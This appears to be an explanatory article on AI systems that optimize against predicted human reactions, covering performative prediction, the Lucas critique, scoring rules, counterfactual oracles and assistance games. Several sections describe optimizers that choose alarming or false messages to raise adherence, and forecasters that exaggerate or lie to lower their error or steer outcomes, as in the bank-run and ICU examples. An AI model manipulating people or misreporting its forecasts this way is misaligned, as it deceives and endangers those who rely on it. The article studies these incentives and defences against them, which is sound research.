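# AI systems optimized against a model of how people will react

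## How human reactions enter what an AI system optimizes

The results of many AI systems depend on how people react. A program that recommends a treatment helps only if the patient takes it, a social media feed gains little from posts that users scroll past, and a self-driving car can join a busy motorway only if another driver makes room. Designers therefore often have such systems choose their outputs partly by how people will probably react. Economists faced the same situation long before machine learning, because governments set taxes and interest rates using forecasts of how firms and households will respond. One risk is *fragile dependence*, where a system may stop performing well when people react differently than it assumes. The other is manipulation, because the system may score better by influencing people's judgement than by giving them better outputs.

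A *policy* is the rule that turns a situation into an output, such as which drug to recommend to a patient or which posts to show a user and in what order. The *objective* is the quantity the policy should maximize, such as expected health or expected clicks. *Reinforcement learning* improves a policy by trial and error. The policy acts with some randomness, each action receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then makes the actions with high rewards more likely. A *response model* is whatever a system uses to predict how people will react to its outputs. It may be explicit, like an equation an engineer wrote down, or implicit, like a pattern in a neural network's weights that nobody has located. Often the reaction that matters is whether the person does what the system recommends, and the probability that they do is called *adherence*, or compliance.

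An AI system that does not explicitly model human reactions still makes an assumption about them. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) points out that most algorithms for recommending decisions assume that the human decision maker will carry out every recommendation, which amounts to a response model with an adherence of 1. Actual adherence can be much lower. The paper cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71.24% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%, and a World Health Organization finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%.

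### Three routes

Designers can give a system an explicit model of people's reactions to plan with, train it on people's feedback or behaviour, or retrain it on data that its earlier outputs have shaped.

The For You feed on the social network X ranks posts with an explicit model of how users will react. The documentation for its May 2026 code release describes a neural network that estimates, for each candidate post, the probability that the user will take actions such as liking it, replying, reposting it, blocking its author or reporting it (X, 2026). A post's score is the weighted sum Σ weight × P(action), with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version of the code back from the user's timeline and found that the parts that filter and rank posts are among the least open to inspection. Outsiders can see little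 of how the model predicts reactions.

An explicit response model can also be based on assumptions about people's motives. Some loan applicants open extra credit accounts to improve their score, and some college applicants retake a test. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) reviews research on scoring rules that account for this behavior. In the usual model, each applicant chooses the change that maximizes the value of a better score minus the cost of the change. Most of this work makes the strong assumptions that applicants solve this problem perfectly and that the institution knows their costs.

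Cursor, a code editor, trained Tab, its model that proposes the programmer's next edit, on users' reactions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simple version of the reward, which is 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the user accepts with probability p, a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The policy that collects the most reward therefore shows nothing when p is below 0.25. No engineer wrote a model of acceptance into the policy. Jackson and colleagues presume that the network develops some estimate of p, in whatever form the optimizer finds. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

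Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, its coding model, producing a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that the user is the hardest part of the coding environment to simulate. A *user simulator*, a program that stands in for people during training, introduces modelling error. Training on real users avoids this error, but it optimizes the model for whatever the reward happens to record about them. At one point, training pushed Composer toward asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward could not penalize code that Composer had not written. The team noticed the effect on editing rates and changed the reward.

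Retraining can bring human reactions into what a system optimizes without anyone intending it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, the extra burden pushes the applicant into default, and the default enters the next round of training data as evidence that the model was right. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it forecasts. When a hospital model predicts a high risk of readmission, the patient gets follow-up care and stays out of hospital, and the records then make similar patients look safe. Research on *performative prediction*, in which publishing or acting on a prediction changes the outcome, studies such loops. The response model is implicit in the training data, which show how people behave while an earlier version of the system is acting on them.

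Systems often combine these routes. X's feed chooses posts using predicted reactions, but the network that makes those predictions learns from users' past engagement, some of which was with posts that earlier rankings had picked.

### A worked example

Suppose a system advises patients and can recommend one of two treatments. The full treatment is worth 10 to a patient who completes it and −10 to one who abandons it halfway. The milder treatment is worth 4 either way. If the patient completes the full treatment with probability p, its expected value is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which is more than 4 only when p exceeds 0.7.

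| Adherence p | Full treatment | Milder treatment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 | Milder |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | Milder |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 0.8 | 6 | 4 | Full |
| 0.9 | 8 | 4 | Full |

For a patient whose adherence is 0.6, a system with the correct estimate recommends the milder treatment and obtains 4, even though the full treatment is better for anyone who finishes it. The system is adapting to people, which is what Grand-Clément and Pauphilet designed their method to do. They fit the recommendation to the level of adherence and do not try to raise it. In their model, a person who departs from the advice falls back on their usual practice, and they prove that even rare departures can make results arbitrarily worse than that usual practice alone. The better recommendation depends on what people do when they depart from the advice, as well as how often they depart from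 it. If abandoning the full treatment merely left the patient at 0, its expected value would be 10p, and it would be the better choice at any p above 0.4.

Now suppose the designers assume that p is 0.9. The system forecasts a value of 8 for the full treatment and recommends it. If p is really 0.5, patients get 0 on average, when the milder treatment would have given them 4. This mismatch between assumed and actual behaviour is called *misspecification*, and it does not always do harm. If p is really 0.8, the forecast is too high by 2, but the full treatment is still the right recommendation. The recommendation is wrong only if the true p is below 0.7, and the forecast doesn't show whether it is, because it is calculated from the assumed p.

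So far p has been a fact about the patient, but a system that also writes the message accompanying its recommendation can change how the patient reacts. Suppose alarming wording raises adherence from 0.6 to 0.9. The value of the full treatment rises from 2 to 8, above the milder one's 4, so an optimizer that controls the wording will select the alarming version. The calculation has no term for whether the wording is true or for the fright it causes. A good doctor would give a clear warning to a patient who has underrated a real danger, but the result of the calculation would be the same if the danger were invented. Each extra percentage point of adherence adds 0.2 to the value of the full treatment, so a search over possible messages will move toward whichever one raises adherence the most.

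*Manipulation*, broadly meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, can enter at this point even if nobody asked for it. Researchers disagree about the precise definition. The message might also change what the patient wants from treatment, which is called a *preference shift*, and the fixed values of 10, −10 and 4 would not reflect that change.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) makes a similar distinction for predictive models in general. A platform can predict well by *learning*, which means fitting people's behaviour as it currently is, or by *steering*, which means pushing behaviour toward a pattern on which its model makes smaller errors. The accuracy a platform measures after deployment combines the effects of both.

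### Why systems need to foresee reactions

Ignoring how people will react is seldom the safe choice. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes self-driving cars that treat other drivers as obstacles and plan to stay out of their way. Such a car may never merge onto a highway, because it doesn't account for drivers slowing down when it starts to merge. Dragan's group instead gave a car a model of the other driver's goals, which it used to compute that driver's best response to each movement it could make. In a driving simulator, this car scored significantly higher on its own objective than one that treated people as obstacles.

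The group also studied a robot that hands objects to people. People tend to grasp an object in whatever way is comfortable at the time, even if they must then twist an arm to put it down. A robot that models this short-sightedness can hold the object so that the comfortable grasp also works well for the next step. This changes how the person grasps the object and reduces their strain. *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving* (2022) lists similar uses, such as keeping the load on a person's joints within limits when a robot and a person lift something together.

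Predictions about people are often meant to change what happens to them. Hospitals, for example, forecast disease to prevent it. Perdomo (2025) calls this influence "a feature, not a bug" in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

The handover robot and the person share the goal of low strain, while the merging car serves its own passenger and slightly inconveniences the driver who brakes for it. Both systems use nearly the same computation. They predict the response to each available action, then take the action whose predicted response scores best. Whose interests they serve therefore depends largely on where the objective comes from. Research on *assistance games* starts from a goal that the person and the machine share but only the person knows.

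Frequent correction can make up for a poor response model. In an online study, Dragan's group had 234 people solve route-planning puzzles with a robot partner that wrongly assumed its human teammate would follow the jointly optimal plan. The robot made the same assumption in both versions, but teams finished significantly faster when it recomputed the plan after each target the person reached than when it kept to the original plan. Correction helps less in the treatment example, because the loss has already occurred by the time a patient has stopped halfway.

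### The Lucas critique

Even an accurate response model can fail once someone acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic statement of this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time compared policies by fitting equations to past data and running the same equations under each policy. Lucas objected that such equations summarize decisions people made while expecting a certain kind of policy. A new policy changes those expectations, which changes the decisions and therefore the equations. The models had the form y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)), where y is the state of the economy, x stands for policy and other outside influences, ε for random shocks and θ for the parameters that describe behaviour. The standard method held θ fixed. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), which depends on the policy rule, described by λ.

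One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for investment. Existing estimates treated the credit as permanent, but governments wanted to use it as a temporary stimulus, and firms that expect a credit to lapse have a reason to invest while it lasts. In his illustrative calculation, a credit that firms know to be frequent but always short-lived has about seven times the effect of one they believe to be permanent. In a more realistic case, where the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Another example is inflation. Producers who see their own prices rise cannot tell at once whether all prices are rising, so unexpected inflation leads them to produce more, and in past data higher inflation goes with higher output. A government that tries to exploit this pattern with permanently higher inflation gets no lasting gain, because producers come to expect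 it.

Better estimation would not have helped, because Lucas was explicit that his argument concerned the gap between true behaviour before and after a policy change, not errors in measuring the earlier behaviour. Similarly, the alarming message's adherence of 0.9 may have been measured correctly when patients rarely received such warnings. If every recommendation carries one, patients may learn to discount them. If p drops back to 0.6, a system that still assumes 0.9 will keep recommending a treatment worth 2 when it could have had 4. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) derives the related result that, when an algorithm advises a person, an initially correct estimate of how the person weighs the evidence becomes inaccurate as the person learns.

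Economists have usually responded by modelling the preferences and technology that produce the behaviour. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) applies this argument to machine learning. A black-box model that fits behaviour under one policy is biased under another, whereas a model that represents preferences and technology separately from the policy can recompute behaviour under the new one. This approach assumes that preferences stay the same when the policy changes, which is not true if a system's outputs change them.

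The critique is weaker when a change is small. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument from earlier work that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change in policy, so estimates from past data remain usable in the meantime. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who adjust a system in small steps, though small steps in one direction can add up to a large change.

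Another approach is to keep refitting the model of how people respond. Lucas observed that forecasters already did this, and that it worked well over a few quarters but was no help in predicting the long-run effects of a policy. Composer does the same thing much faster, on a five-hour cycle. This keeps the response model current, but it means learning from people who are already reacting to the previous version.

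Lucas concluded that policy makers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence", because responses are predictable only when people understand the rule they are responding to. An accurate account of what happens to patients who stop treatment halfway can keep its effect after patients learn why the system shows it to them, but a false alarm probably loses its effect.

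## Theory of predictions that change what they predict

When a navigation app sends thousands of drivers leaving a concert down the same quick side road, the road fills up and the app's estimate turns out wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this as a guiding example. The app's forecast is *self-negating*, because announcing it pushes the outcome away from what was predicted. The opposite is a *self-fulfilling* forecast, such as the bank's rating that pushed a loan applicant into default.

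Long before machine learning, social scientists asked whether a public forecast could ever be right. As Perdomo recounts, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954, Herbert Simon answered him with fixed-point theorems, as did Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in joint work.

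Suppose a published forecast p of a candidate's vote share produces an actual share of 0.66 − 0.2p, because some supporters stay home when their candidate looks strong. A forecast of 0.60 then produces a share of 0.54 and is wrong. A forecast of 0.55 produces a share of 0.55, so it is a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still right after people react to it. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one fixed point exists, because a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge must cross the diagonal. The 1954 proofs established that accurate forecasts exist but gave no efficient way to find them.

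### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) restated the problem in machine learning terms and named it performative prediction. In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from a fixed distribution D, and the goal of training is to find the model parameters θ with the lowest average *loss*. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. Performative prediction replaces D with a *distribution map* D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The distribution map is the true pattern of reactions that a response model is meant to approximate.

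The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A *performative optimum* is a model with the lowest performative risk. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model better fits the data its deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The two can differ because the test for stability evaluates every model on the data this model produced, even though people would have reacted differently to another model.

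The framework assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. This assumption fails when patients gradually learn to discount alarming messages, as one would expect from the Lucas critique.

A coin whose bias responds to the prediction shows the difference between stable and optimal models. A feature x is either 1 or −1, the probability of heads is ½ + μx + εθx, and the model predicts ½ + θx. The coin's own bias is μ, and ε is how strongly it responds to the prediction. If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and x = 1, heads has a probability of 0.70 before anyone deploys a model. A model that learns this predicts 0.70, which raises the probability to 0.72. Retraining gives a prediction of 0.72, which raises the probability slightly again. The process settles at the stable model, θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.222, where the prediction and the probability are both 0.722.

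The optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.25. It predicts 0.75 when the true probability is 0.725. The prediction is too high by 2.5 percentage points, and yet its average squared error is 0.2000, against 0.2006 for the accurate one. The reason is that the expected squared error of a prediction p, when the true probability is q, has two parts:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the penalty for inaccuracy. The second is the uncertainty of the event itself, which is greatest when q is ½ and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Exaggerating adds 0.0006 to the first part, but it also makes the coin more lopsided, which reduces the second by 0.0012.

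The gain is tiny because this coin hardly responds. With the same μ and stronger responses, the optimal exaggeration grows quickly:

| Strength of response ε | Stable prediction (accurate) | Optimal prediction | Probability under the optimal prediction | Squared error, stable | Squared error, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 0.1 | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.2006 | 0.2000 |
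| 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |
| 0.25 | 0.767 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.1789 | 0.1700 |

### When retraining converges

Most organizations deal with shifting data by retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

The constant ε is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. If the parameters of two models differ by a distance d, the distributions they produce differ by at most εd. The paper measures this difference by the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. The constant β is the *smoothness* of the loss, a limit on how fast its slope changes when the data or the parameters change. If β is large, a small shift in the data can move the best-fitting parameters a long way. The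 constant γ measures *strong convexity*, the minimum curvature of the loss. If γ is large, the loss rises steeply away from the best fit, which limits how far the best fit moves when the data shift.

One round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds bring a model about a thousand times closer to the stable point. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

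The theorem's other conditions are also necessary, because for each one the paper constructs a case where retraining fails without it. In a simple case, retraining fails because people's reactions jump suddenly. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, and no stable forecast exists. Jumps like this are common in practice. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff.

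Convergence to a stable model does not guarantee good performance. The 2020 paper proves that stable and optimal parameters are never further apart than 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data, so the two nearly coincide when people react weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that L is often so large that this bound is too loose to be useful, and constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

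In their construction, the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², and deploying θ makes every data point equal to εθ. If β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, the condition for convergence is satisfied and the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is lower the further θ is from zero. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. A model that starts at θ = 8 has a risk of −16. The next two models have θ = 6 and θ = 4.5, with risks of −9 and about −5, and the sequence converges to θ = 0, where the risk is 0, the worst possible. At every step the new model fits the latest data better than the old one, so an engineer who checked each update against current data would approve all of them.

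In this problem, retraining leads to the worst model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to someone in an online echo chamber, who hears their ideas confirmed without learning whether those ideas hold up elsewhere.

Finding the optimum requires anticipating how people will react. Miller and colleagues propose estimating the distribution map first and then choosing the model that does best against the estimate. They prove that, for some kinds of reaction, this needs much less data than general-purpose trial and error, but the result depends on an explicit response model, which may be misspecified. The optimum is also hard to verify. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that anyone can check whether a model is stable with data from its own deployment, but showing that it is optimal requires knowing how people would have reacted to every alternative.

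### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

Perdomo used these tools to return to the 1954 question, asking whether a forecaster can find an accurate public forecast even when reactions jump. He judged accuracy by *calibration*. A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens in 30% of the cases given a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other number. A stricter version also requires this within many subgroups of people.

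His answer is that a forecaster can always achieve calibration efficiently, however people react, as long as forecasts affect only outcomes and the outcomes lie within a bounded range. The first condition excludes loan applicants who change their features to suit the model. His method uses existing algorithms that stay calibrated even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. One such algorithm records past errors, weights them by how similar each past case is to the present one, and picks the forecast at which the weighted errors cancel. After n rounds, the final predictor handles each new case with one of its n earlier versions, chosen at random. Its calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, about as fast as when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

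Perdomo then showed that good calibration can be worth little. In his example, a forecast p makes the event happen with probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is right, because the event's probability is always 0.01 above or below it. A forecaster who randomizes evenly between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average and almost perfectly calibrated, but has a squared error of about 0.25, the worst that any forecaster could get in this example. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, gives a squared error of only 0.01, because the event's probability becomes 0.01 or 0.99 respectively.

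He also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, the calibrated predictors his method finds are performatively stable, so they have the weakness that Miller and colleagues found in stable models.

In medicine, the same weakness can lead to deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital, based on realistic assumptions, that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital wants to treat fewer of them, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the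 patients who benefited most.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it, while 70% of those with slow-growing tumours survive with it. The gap in survival between the groups grows from 30 to 50 percentage points when the hospital uses the model to withhold radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours. Hospitals often judge a model by its *discrimination*, meaning how reliably it ranks survivors above those who die, and here discrimination improves because more patients with fast-growing tumours die. A calibration check would reveal the problem at first, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. Retraining would correct the prediction to 20%, but the hospital would still withhold the treatment, so the new model would be calibrated and stable without patients being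 any better off.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no feature. They prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes, so it is useless for deciding treatment. A model that helps patients may well become less accurate, because fewer of them die than it predicted. Measuring a model's accuracy after deployment therefore cannot establish whether deploying it helped.

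The error can go unnoticed in hospital records for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers ECMO, a scarce therapy in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. If a model predicts that stem-cell transplant patients have less than a 10% chance of survival and a unit stops offering them ECMO, their survival rate may fall further. The technology could later improve enough to save such patients, but the unit would have no data showing it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) adds that a forecast can interfere with learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withhold treatment from a patient who would have died even with it, the patient may die from the lack of treatment, and the death then looks like confirmation that treatment was futile.

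### Whether a predictor should steer

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as match them, because in his example steering cuts the squared error from 0.25 to 0.01. AI alignment researchers see this incentive to steer outcomes as a danger, and often discuss it in terms of an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein warn in an Alignment Forum post that an oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to make the world more predictable. Human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds might be ones where people are dead or controlled by a hostile system.

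Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about what the objective should contain. In Perdomo's example, the forecasts 0 and 1 have the same error, so if the event is a student dropping out of school, accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer a 1% dropout rate to a 99% one. Perdomo notes that a designer can put the outcome into the loss, for example by rewarding higher graduation directly. The system then steers toward an outcome people have chosen, but its forecast becomes a decision about what should happen. Hudson and Treutlein object that an oracle that picks the best outcome for humanity needs a correct account of what is best, and avoiding that problem was a main reason for building an oracle instead of an agent.

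The case for steering is therefore strong when the goal is narrow and agreed on, such as graduation, and the people affected can see what the system is doing, but weak for a general forecaster whose objective is accuracy.

It is uncertain how often ordinary training would produce steering. When a model is trained only on historical data, its predictions cannot affect the outcomes, so training does not reward influence. How the model will behave once people start to act on its forecasts is an open question. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways that steering could still arise. A model might search for the prediction with the best expected score, or developers might keep the models that score best once deployed, which favours models that influence outcomes. The size of the effect depends on how much power a predictor has over people, which researchers have measured for search engines.

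### Why scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, and people have long used such rules to pay experts and train models. A rule is *strictly proper* if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting what they really believe. Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. If an expert believes the probability of rain is 0.7, the expected squared error of reporting p is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest at p = 0.7. The 0.21 is the variance of the outcome, which the report cannot change.

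If the forecast can change the event's probability, an honest forecast is no longer guaranteed to score best. At an honest fixed point, the inaccuracy term (p − q)² is at its minimum, so a very slight exaggeration barely increases it. The uncertainty term q(1 − q) is on a slope there, so the same exaggeration reduces it by more. The forecaster therefore does better by exaggerating at least a little, unless the event's probability is exactly ½ or the forecast has no influence at that point. For squared error and a linear reaction, the best exaggeration equals the slope of the reaction times the forecast's distance from ½. In the coin example with ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025.

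*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, people can react in ways that make an honest forecast score worse than a dishonest one. In these cases there is only one fixed point, a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it, but a different forecast has a higher expected score. This can happen even when people respond by less than the forecast changes. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never honest, except possibly when it is 0 or 1.

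The errors can be large when the forecast strongly influences the outcome. One simulation generated random linear reactions over five possible outcomes and computed the best report under the quadratic rule (equivalent to squared error). Across 948 cases, the average distance between the report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These reactions were fairly strong, so the figure is a poor guide to the error of a forecaster whom few people listen to.

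In their bank run example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the probability of a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The reaction curve has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected squared error of 0.09. But a forecast of 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected squared error of only 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. An AI that maximized its score would therefore forecast a certain run, even though the bank would probably have avoided one if the forecast had been 10%.

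For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the best report as close to honest as the designer wants. These rules penalize misreports very unevenly. If the reaction has a slope of up to 0.5 and the designer wants errors below 0.01, the rule must penalize a small misreport near a probability of two thirds about 360 times as heavily as the same misreport near one half. A model trained this way would learn to forecast well in one range and badly in another. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that achieves the goal has this defect, and that no rule achieves it for three or more outcomes.

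Another approach changes the training procedure instead of the scoring rule. Repeated retraining treats the current outcome probabilities as given when choosing the next forecast, so exaggerating the forecast would not improve its expected score. If retraining converges, it ends at a fixed point. Prediction markets in which each trader has little weight come close to fixed points for a similar reason. The fixed point that retraining reaches depends on the initial forecast. On the bank's reaction curve, forecasts that start below 60% drift to 10%, while those that start above 60% drift to 90%, which is accurate but probably ruins the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this approach safer than optimizing the score because the process does not select a fixed point to serve a goal.

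### Competing predictors

Forecasts often affect outcomes by influencing the decisions of people who read them. Hudson considers an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. A certain type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error for these patients is exactly 70%, which is just low enough to deny them the care. 90% of them then die, and the expected error is 0.13. A forecast just above 70% would get them the care and save most of them, but its expected error would be about 0.41.

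Asking for a separate forecast for each action, so that the unit can compare them, doesn't solve the problem with a single predictor, because the predictor can lower its expected error by lying. If it honestly reports a risk of 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the unit provides the care and the expected error is 0.16. If it claims that the risk with extra care is 95%, the unit withholds the care, nobody tests the false claim, and the expected error on the accurate 90% forecast is 0.09. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single predictor honest if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

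Hudson proposes using two or more predictors and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards a more predictable action, because that helps every predictor equally. Lying also becomes risky. Suppose one predictor claims a 95% risk with extra care while a competitor reports the true 20%. If the unit acts on the more favourable forecast for each action, it provides the care. The liar's error is then about 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the competitor. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no predictor could gain by changing its report alone, the decision maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth. He also proves that only scoring rules of this zero-sum form can achieve this, so developers would have to build it in deliberately.

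The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and reach an equilibrium. It also assumes that the listed actions are specific enough that a forecast can't affect how they are carried out. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecast that they won't enjoy the meal might still push them to order something cheap. Specifying actions in detail can make the list long, but the decision maker can keep splitting it in half, so about a thousand actions take ten comparisons. The basic scheme doesn't strictly reward honesty about actions that nobody takes, although choosing at random among acceptable actions can provide that reward.

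Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training procedure that let the networks benefit from influencing the decision. Without the zero-sum score, the networks became very accurate about the actions they induced but less accurate about actions overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With it, both accuracy and results kept improving. The zero-sum score also removed manipulation that networks had already learned, and did so best when the two competing forecasts differed slightly, which is mildly encouraging about the assumption of shared knowledge. The test is too small to show how large models with different information would behave.

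### Answers that nobody reads

A more direct way to remove the incentive is to reward an oracle only when nobody has read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this a counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. If E is the event that the answer stays hidden and F is the quantity being predicted, the best possible answer is the expected value of F given E. The oracle gains nothing from influencing readers, because its reward never depends on what happens after someone reads its answer.

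The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody heard its forecast, so the forecast can be wrong once people hear it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed amount when nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted figure when people did. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but stayed well above zero on public ones. For a company that would earn 6 if left alone, the trained oracle predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 if that prediction is made public. A public forecast would have to be 10.5 to come true.

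This can be an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out to be self-negating. Someone deciding whether to act on a risk needs to know what will happen if nobody acts, and a counterfactual oracle's answer comes close to that. The oracle is less useful for routine forecasts that everyone reads, such as traffic forecasts, because people want to know what will happen once the forecast is public.

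Training is also slow, because a system that hides one answer in a hundred learns from only one question in a hundred, and users go without an answer to that question. The automatic process must be able to score each answer, so a question about whether a treatment works is useful for training only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the model that the system plans with. This avoids withholding real answers, but the oracle's forecasts then depend on how well that model represents a world without those answers.

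Users can undo the protection by accident. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if an answer stays hidden and users put the same question to a second oracle, the first oracle may predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Hudson and Treutlein extend the point to competing companies. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each asked its own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices, each oracle would assume that its own answer was hidden but that the public could read the other's. The oracles would adjust to each other until they reached a fixed point, the kind of self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to rule out. To prevent this, an oracle would have to predict a world in which no oracles exist or could exist, and Hudson and Treutlein write that nobody currently knows how to train for that.

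## Theory of assistants that infer what a person wants

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing by influencing people, because its reward comes only from answers that nobody reads. An assistant cannot work this way, since the person it helps sees what it does and reacts. Research on assistance games instead gives the machine the person's own reward, so influencing the person increases the machine's reward only if it leaves them better off. But the machine doesn't know what the person wants, so it has to infer this from their behaviour, which requires a response model.

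### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to fix two flaws in an older method, inverse reinforcement learning. That method observes someone acting and works out which reward function would make their behaviour optimal. A robot that adopted this reward function as its own would learn from a sleepy person to want coffee for itself, when it should learn to bring the person coffee. The method also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as if no robot were watching, which rules out teaching the robot.

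The game has two players, a person and a machine. In each round both observe the state of the world s, the person takes an action a and the machine takes an action m, and the next state depends on all three. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a, m; θ). The parameter θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, though both players know how probable each of its values was at the start. Each player tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards may count for less.

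The machine keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible θ, and updates it after every action the person takes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and this belief. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information, although it is still hard.

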